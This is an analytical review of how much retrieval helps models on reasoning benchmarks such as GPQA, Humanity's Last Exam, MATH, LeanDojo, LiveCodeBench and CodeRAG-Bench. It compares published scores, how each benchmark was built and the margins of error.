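### ReasonIR on MMLU and GPQA

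Shao and colleagues also used MMLU and GPQA to test whether better documents lead to better exam answers. The full GPQA set has 448 questions by experts in biology, physics and chemistry, according to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024). The G and P stand for "Google-proof", because a search engine should not be enough to answer the questions. Skilled, motivated and well-resourced people from outside the field got 34% right, compared with 25% for blind guessing. By the formula above, they knew about 12% of the answers. A non-expert who doesn't recognise the principle behind a question has trouble searching for it, as does a retriever that matches only the question's surface topic.

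Llama 3.1 8B answered the MMLU questions, and Qwen2.5-7B answered the GPQA questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the retriever used the original question as its query.

| Source of documents | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (closed-book) | 71.1 | 31.3 |
| Contriever | 72.0 | 36.4 |
| GRIT-7B | 74.1 | 32.3 |
| Web search (you.com) | not tested | 33.8 |
| ReasonIR-8B | 75.0 | 38.4 |

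Rewriting the queries raised ReasonIR's MMLU score to 75.6% but lowered its GPQA score to 35.4%, probably because a 7-billion-parameter model writes poor queries for GPQA's harder questions. The paper's headline gains of 6.4% on MMLU and 22.6% on GPQA are relative to the closed-book scores and use the better kind of query for each exam. They equal 4.5 and 7.1 percentage points.

The 4.5-point gain on MMLU is modest. Wang and colleagues tried 24 reasonable prompts and found that the choice of prompt usually changed a model's MMLU score by 4 to 5 points, so the gain is convincing only if the runs used the same wording apart from the added documents. On MMLU-Pro, the choice of prompt usually changed scores by about 2 points. This makes MMLU-Pro better for detecting small gains, but Shao and colleagues didn't use it.

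The GPQA gain is larger but is based on few questions. The percentages are consistent with a test of 198 questions, the size of the GPQA Diamond subset. If that was the test, the 7.1-point gain is 14 questions, and each score has a margin of error of nearly 7 points either way. After the correction for guessing, the model's score was about 8% without documents and 18% with the documents ReasonIR retrieved. That would be a big improvement if it held up on a larger test.

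To reduce computation, Shao and colleagues also had Contriever pick 1,000 passages from a very large corpus and let the retrievers choose only from the resulting pool. ReasonIR was built to find documents that other retrievers miss, but in this setup it could not find any that Contriever had missed. A test on the full corpus might show a larger gain, or a smaller one if the extra documents were mostly noise.

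GPQA is no longer of much use for such experiments with the strongest models. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 averaged 94.1% on GPQA Diamond and plans to stop reporting the benchmark because it is saturated. Mythos 5 missed about 12 questions, so a retriever could add at most 6 points.

### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

Phan and colleagues wanted Humanity's Last Exam to stay hard for longer. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, which had to be "non-searchable", and a question went forward only if several leading models failed it. On multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed this test, and expert reviewers chose the final exam from these.

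Only 24% of the 2,500 questions are multiple-choice, each with at least five options, so blind guessing earns at most 0.24 × 1/5, or about 5%. GPT-4o scored 2.7% in early 2025, which is worse than guessing. The screening kept questions that models of that generation got wrong, which helps explain the low score.

The exam's questions differ a lot in how tools could help answer them. One asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. An anatomy paper might give the number, though a quick search doesn't find it. Another describes a random process on a graph (a set of points joined by lines) and asks for which of five classes of graph it settles into a uniform distribution. A search would probably not find that result, but a short program could simulate the process on small graphs and rule out options.

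The table gives percentage scores that Anthropic listed in June 2026. Anthropic took the GPT and Gemini figures from published results, so those models may have had different tools.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4 | 51.4 | 7.0 |
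| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 |

For Mythos 5, "tools" meant web search, fetching pages, running code, and calling the other tools from within code. Tools raised its score by a net 5.5 points, or about 140 questions. Mythos 5 may have found a fact, such as the number of tendons, found a method and applied it, or computed an answer without reading any pages. It may also have found leaked answers, although Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if it had confirmed that the model took it from such a site.

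Separating the effect of search from that of code takes four runs of the same model, with no tools (score N), search only (S), code only (C) and both (B). Search adds S − N points when it is the only tool and B − C when the model can already run code. With invented scores of N = 50, S = 54, C = 55 and B = 57, search adds 4 points alone but only 2 on top of code, because the model can solve some questions with either tool. Anthropic's two runs correspond to N and B, so the 5.5 points can't be credited to retrieval.

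The models also gain different amounts from tools. Mythos 5 leads Mythos Preview by 2.2 points without tools but trails it by 0.2 points with them. Perhaps Mythos 5 can answer some questions unaided that Mythos Preview needs a search or a program to solve. If so, a smaller gain from tools can reflect a stronger model rather than worse searching.

### QuALITY and its supplied passages

Li and colleagues group QuALITY with MMLU-Pro because both are multiple-choice, but QuALITY is a reading test. Each question has four options and comes with a passage of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, usually a science fiction story or a magazine article. The system has to find the relevant part of that passage but never has to search for a document.

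Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) wanted the questions in *QuALITY* to be ones that a reader couldn't answer by skimming. They hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, who read the whole passage before writing questions about it. Five other people then tried each question with 40 seconds to skim or search the passage and 5 more seconds to choose an option. Another group answered the questions after reading the passage without a time limit. If most of the timed readers got a question wrong but the untimed readers agreed on the answer, it went into the hard subset, which has 3,360 of the 6,737 questions.

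Careful readers answered 93.5% of a sample correctly. The best model in 2021 scored 55.4% overall and 46.7% on the hard subset. Guessing would score 25%. That model was too small to read a whole passage, so a retriever first picked out the parts that best matched the question. Choosing the option with the most words in common with the passage scored 26.6%, barely better than guessing.

*L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for models that read long texts, checked 202 QuALITY questions and found, however, that a system could solve most of them by extracting paragraphs. It added questions about the whole story, such as who speaks the longest dialogue. Pang and colleagues' own data partly support this finding, since the careful readers judged that a question needed at least a third of the passage only 26.1% of the time on the hard subset and 21.7% on the easy one. The two findings are compatible because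 a paragraph may be enough to answer a question and still be hard to find in 40 seconds.

Current models can read a whole QuALITY passage, so they no longer need a retriever to choose parts of it. The useful comparison is a run without the passage, where a model that has never seen the story should score close to 25%. A higher score means that the model remembers the text or can tell from the wording which option is likely. Most of the stories come from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, so a model may well have read them in training.

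## Does competition mathematics such as MATH test retrieval at all?

In its original form, MATH does not test retrieval. Like MMLU-Pro, it comes without documents, and its problems depend on a fairly small set of school-level theorems that a strong model has already learned. Other mathematical tasks need retrieval because the system has to find a theorem, a similar solved problem or a lemma (a smaller result used to prove a larger one).

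### What the dataset contains

Hendrycks and colleagues collected the 12,500 problems in MATH from contests such as the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the harder AIME, and split them into 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, intermediate algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, and precalculus. Difficulty runs from level 1, typical of the first questions in a contest for younger pupils, to level 5, typical of the AIME.

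Every problem in MATH has a worked solution that ends with a boxed answer. The model also boxes its answer, and a program compares only the two boxed answers. Strict formatting rules, such as writing probabilities as simplified fractions, make this possible, and the program treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same answer.

To get a rough idea of human performance, Hendrycks and colleagues gave six university students 20 MATH problems each, with an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved eight. A student with three International Mathematical Olympiad gold medals solved 18 and made arithmetic errors on the other two.

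### One problem, step by step

One MATH problem takes two positive numbers a and b, where a is the larger and ab = 8, and asks how small (a² + b²)/(a − b) can be. The worked solution has four steps:

1. Rewrite the top of the fraction. Since (a − b)² = a² − 2ab + b² and ab = 8, it equals (a − b)² + 16. The identity is recalled. Choosing it, because a − b is also at the bottom of the fraction, is part of the derivation.
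2. Divide by a − b. Writing d for a − b gives d + 16/d. This is derivation.
3. Apply the AM–GM inequality, which states that the average of two positive numbers is at least the square root of their product. So d + 16/d is at least 2√16, or 8. The theorem is recalled.
4. Check that the expression can actually equal 8. This requires d = 4, and the numbers 2√3 + 2 and 2√3 − 2 differ by 4 and multiply to 8. This is derivation.

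A search could supply the identity and the inequality. But the original problem doesn't mention averages, and the sum that the inequality applies to appears only after step 2. As with the question about the spinning skater, a model that knows what to search for has already done much of the reasoning.

Hendrycks and colleagues also show a small GPT-2 model's solution to this problem, which reaches the right answer, 8, through a series of invalid inequalities. The marking program would accept that answer, so a correct boxed answer does not prove that the derivation was sound.

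### The survey's description of MATH

In their survey, Li and colleagues describe the retrieval challenge of MATH as locating theorems, lemmas or formulas "in formal corpora", but their table lists exams and competitions as the source of knowledge for MATH. MATH has no corpus, and its mathematics is not formal in the usual sense of being readable by a proof-checking program. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ordinary mathematical writing partly to avoid needing such a program.

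The description fits some systems in the survey better than it fits MATH. Li and colleagues mention Premise-Retrieval, a 2025 system that retrieves formal lemmas from theorem libraries, so a test of it would need a library to search.

The closest thing to supporting documents in MATH is its worked solutions. Hendrycks and colleagues intended them mainly for training, but they also tested them as hints by giving a GPT-2 model with 0.7 billion parameters part of the correct solution and asking for the final answer. Even with the whole solution except the answer, the model got only about 40% right. Retrieval can't have been the problem, because the model already had the best possible document. Current models are far better at using such hints.

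The survey pairs MATH with AQuA, a set of about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems with written rationales. Li and colleagues argue that the rationales test whether a model can explain its reasoning, but a score based on the chosen option doesn't measure the quality of the explanation. MATH also has written solutions, and neither benchmark supplies documents to retrieve from.

### Searching for a theorem or a similar problem

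*BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2024), the retriever test from the previous section, includes problems from MATH and AQuA in the library that the retriever searches. Three of BRIGHT's 12 parts concern theorems. The table gives the nDCG@10 scores of three retrievers, out of 100.

| What the retriever has to find | Questions | Documents | BM25 (word matching) | OpenAI's retriever | Qwen's retriever |
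|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The statement of a theorem that solves the question | 76 | 23,839 | 4.9 | 11.7 | 32.9 |
| A solved problem that uses the same theorem | 194 | 188,002 | 10.4 | 23.5 | 27.8 |
| A solved problem that uses the same technique as a competition problem | 111 | 188,002 | 6.2 | 8.5 | 14.4 |

Qwen's retriever was the best of the 13 on all three tasks. The first two tasks use TheoremQA questions, which often name the theorem they need. Su and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the questions as everyday situations so that a retriever could not just match the name, then checked the rewritten questions by hand. One example in their instructions turns a differential equation into a question about a growing plant. The theorem statements come from ProofWiki, an online collection of definitions and proofs.

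Competition problems were the hardest to match, which Su and colleagues attribute to people deliberately writing them in varied ways. Two problems may look unrelated but both depend on the Chicken McNugget Theorem. This theorem gives the largest total that nobody can make from packs of two sizes with no common factor (23, for packs of 4 and 9). Su and colleagues identified such pairs using the AoPS Wiki, a site for competition students that links each technique to problems it solves.

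They also tested whether a useful document improves the final answer. GPT-4o answered the questions with no document, with a random one from the library, and with one annotated as useful. The random document helps show whether a gain comes from the content or just from extra text in the prompt. The useful document raised the average score on all three sets, but the gain was statistically significant only on the two TheoremQA sets, so the evidence that even the right document helps is weaker for competition problems.

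*MathNet* (2026) is a mathematics benchmark that explicitly tests retrieval. It has 30,676 Olympiad problems with solutions, from 47 countries and in 17 languages. Experts also picked out pairs of problems that are mathematically equivalent or similar in structure. It has separate tasks for solving problems, finding related ones, and solving problems with retrieved help. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 78.4% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 69.3%. Retrievers that compare meanings struggled to find equivalent problems, which may use quite different words and symbols.

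*Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) presents BRIGHT-Pro, a successor to BRIGHT that leaves out the theorem and coding parts. The paper argues that these parts rely too much on specialised syntax or formal logic to test a general-purpose retriever. That argument is less convincing for the TheoremQA questions, which Su and colleagues had rewritten in everyday language. Because BRIGHT-Pro leaves out the theorem parts, a high score on it is not evidence that a retriever can find theorems.

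### When a similar problem misleads

A solved problem can mislead a model if it looks like the new one but needs a different method. To test this, twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each of 279 level-5 MATH problems for *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), changing as little of the text as they could. The original method solves the simple version but not the hard one. Both versions have a different answer from the original, so a model that repeats a memorised answer will be wrong.

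In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, and the task is to find the probability that three people chosen at random are in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and in ten of these the three sit consecutively, so the answer is 10/120, or 1/12.

In the hard version, the three people give presentations in a set order. They must still sit together, but now the second presenter must sit between the first and third. Only two of the six possible orders allow this, so the answer is 1/36, a third of the original probability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of the ten failures, it answered the original question instead.

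Huang and colleagues tested 18 models without any tools. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of them.

| Model | Original problems | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

Part of the drop on the hard version occurs because the new problems need more advanced mathematics, regardless of any memorisation. To separate the two causes, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They attributed eight of o1-mini's errors and five of Claude's to a memorised method. The sample is small, but it suggests that models sometimes recalled a method without checking that it applied.

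Retrieval could make this mistake more likely. When Huang and colleagues used each hard version as a search query, the retriever nearly always ranked the original problem first among the 279. A real library would be much larger, but a search for similar problems would probably still find the original and its misleading solution.

They then put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped nearly every model on the simple version. On the hard version, it let the large commercial models solve 24% to 40% of the problems they had previously got wrong, perhaps because the old solution contained useful mathematics. But it also made them fail problems they had previously solved, and most models gained less than five points overall. The paragraphs added to GPT-3's prompts on PopQA had a similarly mixed effect.

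### Finding lemmas for formal proofs

Formal proof is the clearest case of mathematics that needs retrieval. Lean is a programming language in which people write theorems and proofs that a computer can check. A person or model proves a theorem by giving a series of commands called tactics. Each tactic changes what remains to be proved, and many must name an existing lemma or definition, called a premise.

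For example, one theorem in Lean's mathematical library says that the greatest common divisor of a number n and itself is n. When n is zero, this follows from the definition. Otherwise, the proof goes as follows:

1. Unfold the definition, which turns gcd(n, n) into gcd(n mod n, n), where n mod n is the remainder when n is divided by itself.
2. Use the premise `mod_self`, which states that this remainder is 0. The goal is now to show that gcd(0, n) = n.
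3. Use the premise `gcd_zero_left`, which states exactly that.

Even when the mathematics is trivial, a Lean prover needs the right premises. A model can solve a MATH problem using the AM–GM inequality without naming it, but in Lean it must cite a premise by its exact name. *LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023) uses a library of 130,262 premises. A proof can use only those that appear earlier in the same file or in imported files, which leaves about 33,000 on average.

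Their system, ReProver, picks 100 of the available premises at each step by comparing them with the current goal. A small language model takes as many of these as will fit and suggests the next tactics. The system tries the most promising ones first and has ten minutes to complete a proof. Lean checks every step, so an invalid argument can't earn credit the way GPT-2's did on the MATH problem.

Yang and colleagues tested ReProver on 2,000 theorems from the library. The library often has blocks of similar theorems with identical proofs, so a model can prove a theorem from memory if a similar one is in the training set. They therefore also divided the theorems into training and test sets in a second way, so that every human-written test proof uses at least one premise that no training proof uses. The figures are the percentage of theorems each system proved.

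| System | Random division | Test proofs with new premises |
|---|---|---|
| ReProver, with retrieval | 51.2 | 26.3 |
| The same kind of model without retrieval | 47.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4, without retrieval | 29.0 | 7.4 |

Retrieval added 3.6 points in the first test and 3.1 in the second. These gains are modest, partly because the retriever often missed premises that the human proofs used. Its top ten results included only 38.4% of these premises in the first test and 27.6% in the second. The model without retrieval could still prove some theorems that seemed to need a new premise, perhaps by finding a different proof or guessing the premise's name.

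*Lean Copilot* (2024) uses the same approach to suggest premises to people writing proofs. It can't check automatically whether a suggestion is useful, because a premise can work in one tactic and fail in another, so it shows the user each premise's statement and, if the file hasn't imported the premise, where to find it.

A current model is far larger than ReProver's and has probably memorized much more of the library, so the 2023 gains are a poor guide to how much retrieval would help it. But it can't have memorized premises added after its training ended, or those in a private library.

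### Where the scores stand

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues tested models that scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH, and estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% through size alone. By February 2025, according to Huang and colleagues, the best reasoning models scored above 90%, so MATH no longer distinguishes between strong models. Builders of search systems still report MATH scores with search switched on, but these systems have little room to improve on the score of a strong model without search.

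Models are also nearing the maximum score on much harder sets. FrontierMath is a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, and its hardest problems, Tier 4, are at the level of research mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 98% on Tier 4 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.0% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI labels the Humanity's Last Exam scores in its table "with tools" but not the FrontierMath scores, so it is unclear whether the models could look anything up on FrontierMath.

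OpenAI also reports that Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best figure of 240. Research like this builds on earlier papers, which a system has to know or find, so retrieval probably matters more there than in a school competition.

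## What does LiveCodeBench measure, and when does a coding test need retrieval?

LiveCodeBench measures how well a model solves puzzles from programming contests. Like a MATH problem, each puzzle includes all the details specific to it, so a model that programs well enough can solve it without looking anything up. Everyday programming needs retrieval more often, because a programmer may have to use an unfamiliar library or find the faulty lines in a project with thousands of files.

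### Contest problems and hidden tests

LiveCodeBench, by Jain and colleagues, is a growing collection of problems from the contest websites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. The version in their 2025 conference paper has 612 problems from contests held between May 2023 and August 2024. Li and colleagues list the benchmark's size as over 500 problems in one table and 1,055 in another. Two LiveCodeBench scores are therefore comparable only if they cover problems from the same dates.

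Besides the example tests in the problem statement, each problem has hidden tests, more than 18 on average, and the model's program must pass all of them. Some hidden inputs are very large, so a correct program still fails if it runs too slowly. If a website did not publish its tests, Jain and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write small programs that generate inputs. They left out problems that accept several outputs, because the grader can't mark them. They also left out the hardest problems, because nearly every model of the time would have scored close to zero on them.

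The usual score, pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt solves a problem. Jain and colleagues estimate it from ten attempts at each problem.

Passing 18 tests is stronger evidence than a correct boxed number on MATH, because a faulty program rarely gives the right output every time. But *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) criticises LiveCodeBench for tests that some wrong programs pass.

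### Four tasks from one problem

One LiveCodeBench problem gives a list of positive integers and asks for the total number of times that the most frequent values occur. In the list 1, 3, 3, 4, 4, both 3 and 4 occur twice, so the answer is 4. Jain and colleagues turn problems like this into four tasks:

- In code generation, the model reads the statement and writes a program.
- In self-repair, a model whose program failed also gets the error message or a failing test, and tries again. A program that returns 2 for this list, for example, has counted the most frequent values but not their occurrences.
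- In code execution, the model gets a program and an input and predicts the output without running anything.
- In test output prediction, the model gets the problem statement and an input but no program, and has to work out the answer, 4.

Models that do well on one task mostly do well on the others, with a correlation above 0.88 for every pair of tasks.

### Scoring by date

Solutions to contest problems appear online soon after the contest, so they may be in the training data of later models. LiveCodeBench records each contest's date so that testers can score a model only on problems newer than its training data. If a developer does not publish the training cutoff date, Jain and colleagues use the model's release date.

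The LiveCodeBench paper reports large drops in scores at about the expected dates. One DeepSeek model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September 2023. GPT-4o's score fell on problems published after November 2023, and Codestral's fell from 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 to 28.3% on later ones.

Harder contests probably don't explain the drops, because they would have lowered every model's score in the same month, and these drops came at different times for different models. Scores on AtCoder problems also stayed fairly level, which suggests that the models had mainly seen LeetCode problems in training.

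Restricting the dates leaves fewer problems. Two months of LeetCode contests provide only about 40, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points. Date limits also don't stop a model from looking up answers if it can search the web during the test, because the solutions are online by then.

### What the survey expects a model to look up

LiveCodeBench's design does not require retrieval, although Li and colleagues write that systems taking it "must retrieve" from sources such as code repositories and forums. The statement for the list problem defines the task, and a solution needs only basic features of the programming language. There is no repository to search, and a newly written puzzle should not have an answer on a forum yet. A contestant might look up a standard algorithm, but a strong model already knows the common ones.

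The other part of their description, about running code and correcting it in the light of test results, is closer to the self-repair task.

*CodeRAG-Bench* (Wang, Asai and colleagues, 2024) tested whether retrieval helps on 400 LiveCodeBench problems. It gave each model five documents from a library of solved programming exercises. GPT-3.5 solved 35.3% of the problems without documents and between 33.5% and 35.8% with them, depending on the retriever. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model went from 30.5% to between 31.5% and 33.8%. Each score has a margin of error of nearly 5 points, so neither result shows a clear effect.

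The library consisted of much easier exercises, so a better library might have helped. Wang and colleagues could not test this with an oracle condition, because LiveCodeBench supplies no documents for it.

### LiveCodeBench Pro

LiveCodeBench Pro is a harder set by a different team. Its first version has 584 problems from before 25 April 2025, taken from Codeforces and contests such as the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics. The team collected them while the contests were running, before solutions appeared online. They left out LeetCode, whose problems are easier and more likely to be in training data.

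The benchmark reports an Elo rating, a measure of skill that comes from chess. Codeforces rates both contestants and problems. A contestant with rating r solves a problem with rating d with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

so the chance is 50% when the two ratings are equal and about 9% when the problem is 400 points above the contestant. Zheng and colleagues treat a model as a contestant and find the rating that best explains which problems it solved, starting from a prior assumption about likely ratings.

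Ratings account for problem difficulty, so they can reverse a ranking based on the share of problems solved. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its high effort setting, solved 75% of the problems that use a technique called two pointers but only 37% of those that use segment trees. The segment-tree problems were much harder, so its rating was 2,495 on them and 1,923 on the two-pointer problems.

Without tools, o4-mini was the best model in June 2025. It solved 83.1% of the easy problems, 53.5% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones (rated above 3,000). The percentages are consistent with 71 problems at each level, so the medium score has a margin of error of about 12 points. Its overall rating of 2,116 put it in the top 1.5% of human contestants.

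Models have improved a lot since then. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* page, which collects published results, lists ratings of 2,176 for GPT-5, 2,439 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2,887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from February 2026. By the formula above, a model rated 2,887 has about a one in three chance of solving a problem rated 3,000, compared with under 1% at o4-mini's rating.

The original LiveCodeBench no longer separates the best models. On Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench leaderboard*, Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 90.5%, Gemini 3.8 Flash is third with 89.5%, and Claude Opus 4.8 is eleventh with 87.8%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's price per token is less than a tenth of Fable 5.1's. Vals AI has archived the benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *LiveCodeBench Benchmark* page lists the older Gemini 3 Pro at 91.7%, higher than any score on Vals AI's leaderboard, so scores from the two sites should not be combined in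 one ranking.

### Known methods and new insights

Experts also sorted the LiveCodeBench Pro problems by whether they depend mainly on knowing a technique, working through a long derivation, or finding a single insight. The models did best on the first two types and worst on the third. A document could supply a known technique, but models have usually memorised those. For a problem that depends on a new insight, there may be nothing useful to retrieve.

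The Codeforces problem Colouring Game illustrates the third type. Alice and Bob take turns painting two neighbouring cells white in a row of red and blue cells. At least one of Alice's two cells must be red, and at least one of Bob's must be blue. The first player who can't move loses, and the program must decide who wins. If one colour has more cells, its player wins. If the numbers are equal, the winner depends only on the lengths of the stretches where the colours alternate.

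A known theorem lets a program calculate a value for each stretch length. Calculating every value is too slow for very long rows, but the values repeat every 34 lengths once a stretch has at least 100 cells. A contestant who notices the pattern can finish the program in about 20 lines. The theorem is in textbooks, but the number 34 comes from running a program on small cases.

### Running code is feedback

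Running a program also gives the model new text from outside, such as an error message or a table of results, but that text contains only what follows from the program and its input. For the list problem, a test can show that a program returned 2 when the right answer was 4, but the model still has to work out why. Retrieval fetches something that another person or program has already written, such as a method the model never learned.

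Zheng and colleagues describe three ways a terminal helps a model in a contest. The model can compile its program and run it on the examples in the problem statement. It can write a slow but reliable second program and compare the two on many small inputs. It can also look for patterns in small cases, as in Colouring Game.

Their comparison of failed programs shows how much the first of these might matter. They examined 125 failed submissions by o3-mini, which could not run code, and 125 by human contestants of similar rating. The model's programs failed the examples in the problem statement in 45 more cases than the humans' programs did. The model made 25 fewer errors than the humans in implementing an idea, but 34 more in the logic of the algorithm.

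How much a terminal helps overall is less certain. OpenAI reported a rating of 2,719 for o4-mini with tools and several attempts. Zheng and colleagues measured 2,334 without tools, at medium effort and with ten attempts, and suggest that tools account for most of the difference. They did not run the same model with and without a terminal, so this is a guess. They also mention search engines among the tools behind such ratings, so some of the difference could come from retrieval.

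Code execution and retrieval can overlap, because a model with a terminal may also be able to use it to retrieve a library's documentation or source code. As on Humanity's Last Exam, a gain "with tools" therefore can't be credited to retrieval alone.

### Retrieving similar olympiad problems

Shi, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?*, measured feedback and retrieval separately. They used 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, a contest for school students, and tried three kinds of help:

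- Feedback: the model saw how its program did on the examples in the statement, wrote down what had gone wrong and tried again, up to three times.
- Textbook: a word-matching retriever added a chapter from an online textbook on contest algorithms.
- Similar problems: the retriever added other olympiad problems with their solutions.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Help given | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
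|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 8.7 |
| Textbook | 2.0 | 10.3 |
| Feedback | 1.0 | 12.4 |
| Similar problems | 5.5 | 14.3 |
| Similar problems and textbook | 6.8 | 12.5 |
| Similar problems and feedback | 8.8 | 20.2 |
| All three | 7.5 | 18.1 |

Similar problems helped GPT-4 more than feedback did, and combining the two helped most. The two seem to help with different problems, since only 46% of the problems GPT-4 newly solved with feedback were also newly solved with similar problems, compared with 70% of those it newly solved with the textbook. Adding the textbook to the similar problems lowered GPT-4's score, possibly because the chapters barely fit in its prompt.

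In one case, GPT-4 failed a problem about finding a cow in a field of brackets, then solved it with the help of another problem about strings of brackets. In another, the original problem and the retrieved one needed the same shortest-path method, and GPT-4 avoided several small errors by copying the structure of the retrieved program.

It was hard to find such problems by searching with the problem statement alone, because Olympiad problems are usually stories, often about cows, and rarely name the algorithm they need. Shi and colleagues therefore had the model draft a solution first and added the draft to the query. The question about the spinning skater was hard to search with for the same reason.

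Removing important parts of the retrieved solutions lowered the score considerably, so the model was probably using their content, not just being reminded of an answer it had memorised. But all the retrieved problems came from the same contest as the test problems, so a more general library might help less. This may also be why the simple exercises in CodeRAG-Bench helped so little on LiveCodeBench.

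These 2024 results come from models that solved few of the problems. Current models do far better on most kinds of contest problems, which leaves less room for a similar example to help. Researchers have continued to work on the search. Li and colleagues mention PERC, a 2025 method that compares problems by their pseudocode, an outline of a program's steps in ordinary words. This should make it easier to match problems with different stories but the same solution.

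### Unfamiliar libraries and changed interfaces

CodeRAG-Bench also covers tasks where the model needs information that isn't in the problem. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o solved without documents and in the oracle condition.

| Task set | What the model has to do | Documents in the oracle condition | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Write a short function | The solution itself | 75.6 | 92.6 |
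| DS-1000 | Use common data science libraries | Library documentation | 52.7 | 51.2 |
| ODEX | Use any of 79 libraries | Library documentation | 44.6 | 44.2 |
| ODEX, rare libraries only | Use one of the 20 least used libraries | Library documentation | 20.7 | 27.6 |
| RepoEval | Write a missing function in a project | Code snippets marked for that function | 32.4 | 46.1 |
| SWE-bench Lite | Fix a reported fault in a project | The files that the real fix changed | 2.3 | 30.7 |

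The HumanEval gain doesn't show much about retrieval, because the model only had to copy the answer. Documentation did not help GPT-4o with common libraries. Wang and colleagues think that strong models have memorised these libraries, just as models tested on PopQA remember facts about popular subjects. Weaker models had more to gain, and most of the code models did better on ODEX with documentation.

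GPT-4o gained 6.9 points on the rare libraries. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 29 tasks, in which case GPT-4o solved two more. But eight of the ten models improved on this set and none got worse, so the documentation probably helped.

The right documentation was hard to find. On DS-1000, the best of ten retrievers scored 33.1 out of 100 on nDCG@10, the ranking score that BRIGHT uses, and plain word matching scored 5.2. A question about reshaping a table of sales figures may share no words with the documentation for the right function.

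Libraries also change. A new version may rename a function or add an option, and a model trained before the change has no information about it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Django, a popular library for building websites. The hidden tests for one task required an option called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced the option at about version 4.1, apparently because it had learned the release notes in training. A model trained before that release would have had to read the notes to get this information.

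### Large repositories

Retrieval helped GPT-4o most on tasks set in a repository, the full set of files in a software project. In RepoEval, the model has to write one missing function, which may have to call others in the same project. In SWE-bench, the model gets a bug report and has to change the right lines in the right files. No public documentation describes how these files fit together, so the repository itself is the corpus to search.

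Wang and colleagues also compared sources of documents. The table shows GPT-4o's scores with the same retriever throughout.

| Source searched | HumanEval | ODEX | RepoEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 44.6 | 32.4 |
| Solved exercises | 94.5 | 49.2 | 35.4 |
| Tutorials | 90.2 | 44.2 | 28.7 |
| Library documentation | 90.9 | 47.6 | 27.8 |
| Stack Overflow | 91.5 | 40.3 | 29.0 |
| Files from other projects | 84.8 | 39.4 | 28.2 |
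| The project's own files | not tested | not tested | 62.2 |

On RepoEval, the project's own files nearly doubled the score, while most other sources lowered it. Adding the other sources to the project's files lowered the score from 62.2% to 54.2%. Stack Overflow, one of the sources that Li and colleagues expect systems to use on LiveCodeBench, lowered scores on both ODEX and RepoEval. It helped on HumanEval, but many of the posts and tutorials retrieved for that benchmark discussed the same exercise and may have revealed the answer.

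On SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4o solved 2.3% of the tasks without retrieval, 21.7% with the best retriever and 30.7% with the right files. Better retrieval could therefore have added at most about nine percentage points in this set-up. The model failed the other 69.3% of the tasks even with the right files.

Li and colleagues also describe CodeRAG, a 2025 system (unrelated to CodeRAG-Bench) that retrieves code from repositories. Coding agents can now search a repository themselves, opening files and running tests. An agent has to find the right file, and it chooses which file to open next based on what it has read so far. Repository tasks therefore require some of the repeated searching that contest problems don't.

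### Refactoring Oracle

The survey's other main coding benchmark, Refactoring Oracle, fits the group poorly. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, for example by renaming a function or moving it to another file. Tsantalis and colleagues built the benchmark to test refactoring detectors, programs that compare two versions of a project and list the refactorings between them. A detector is given both versions, so it doesn't need to retrieve anything. Its score depends on how many of the benchmark's known refactorings it finds and how many false ones it reports.

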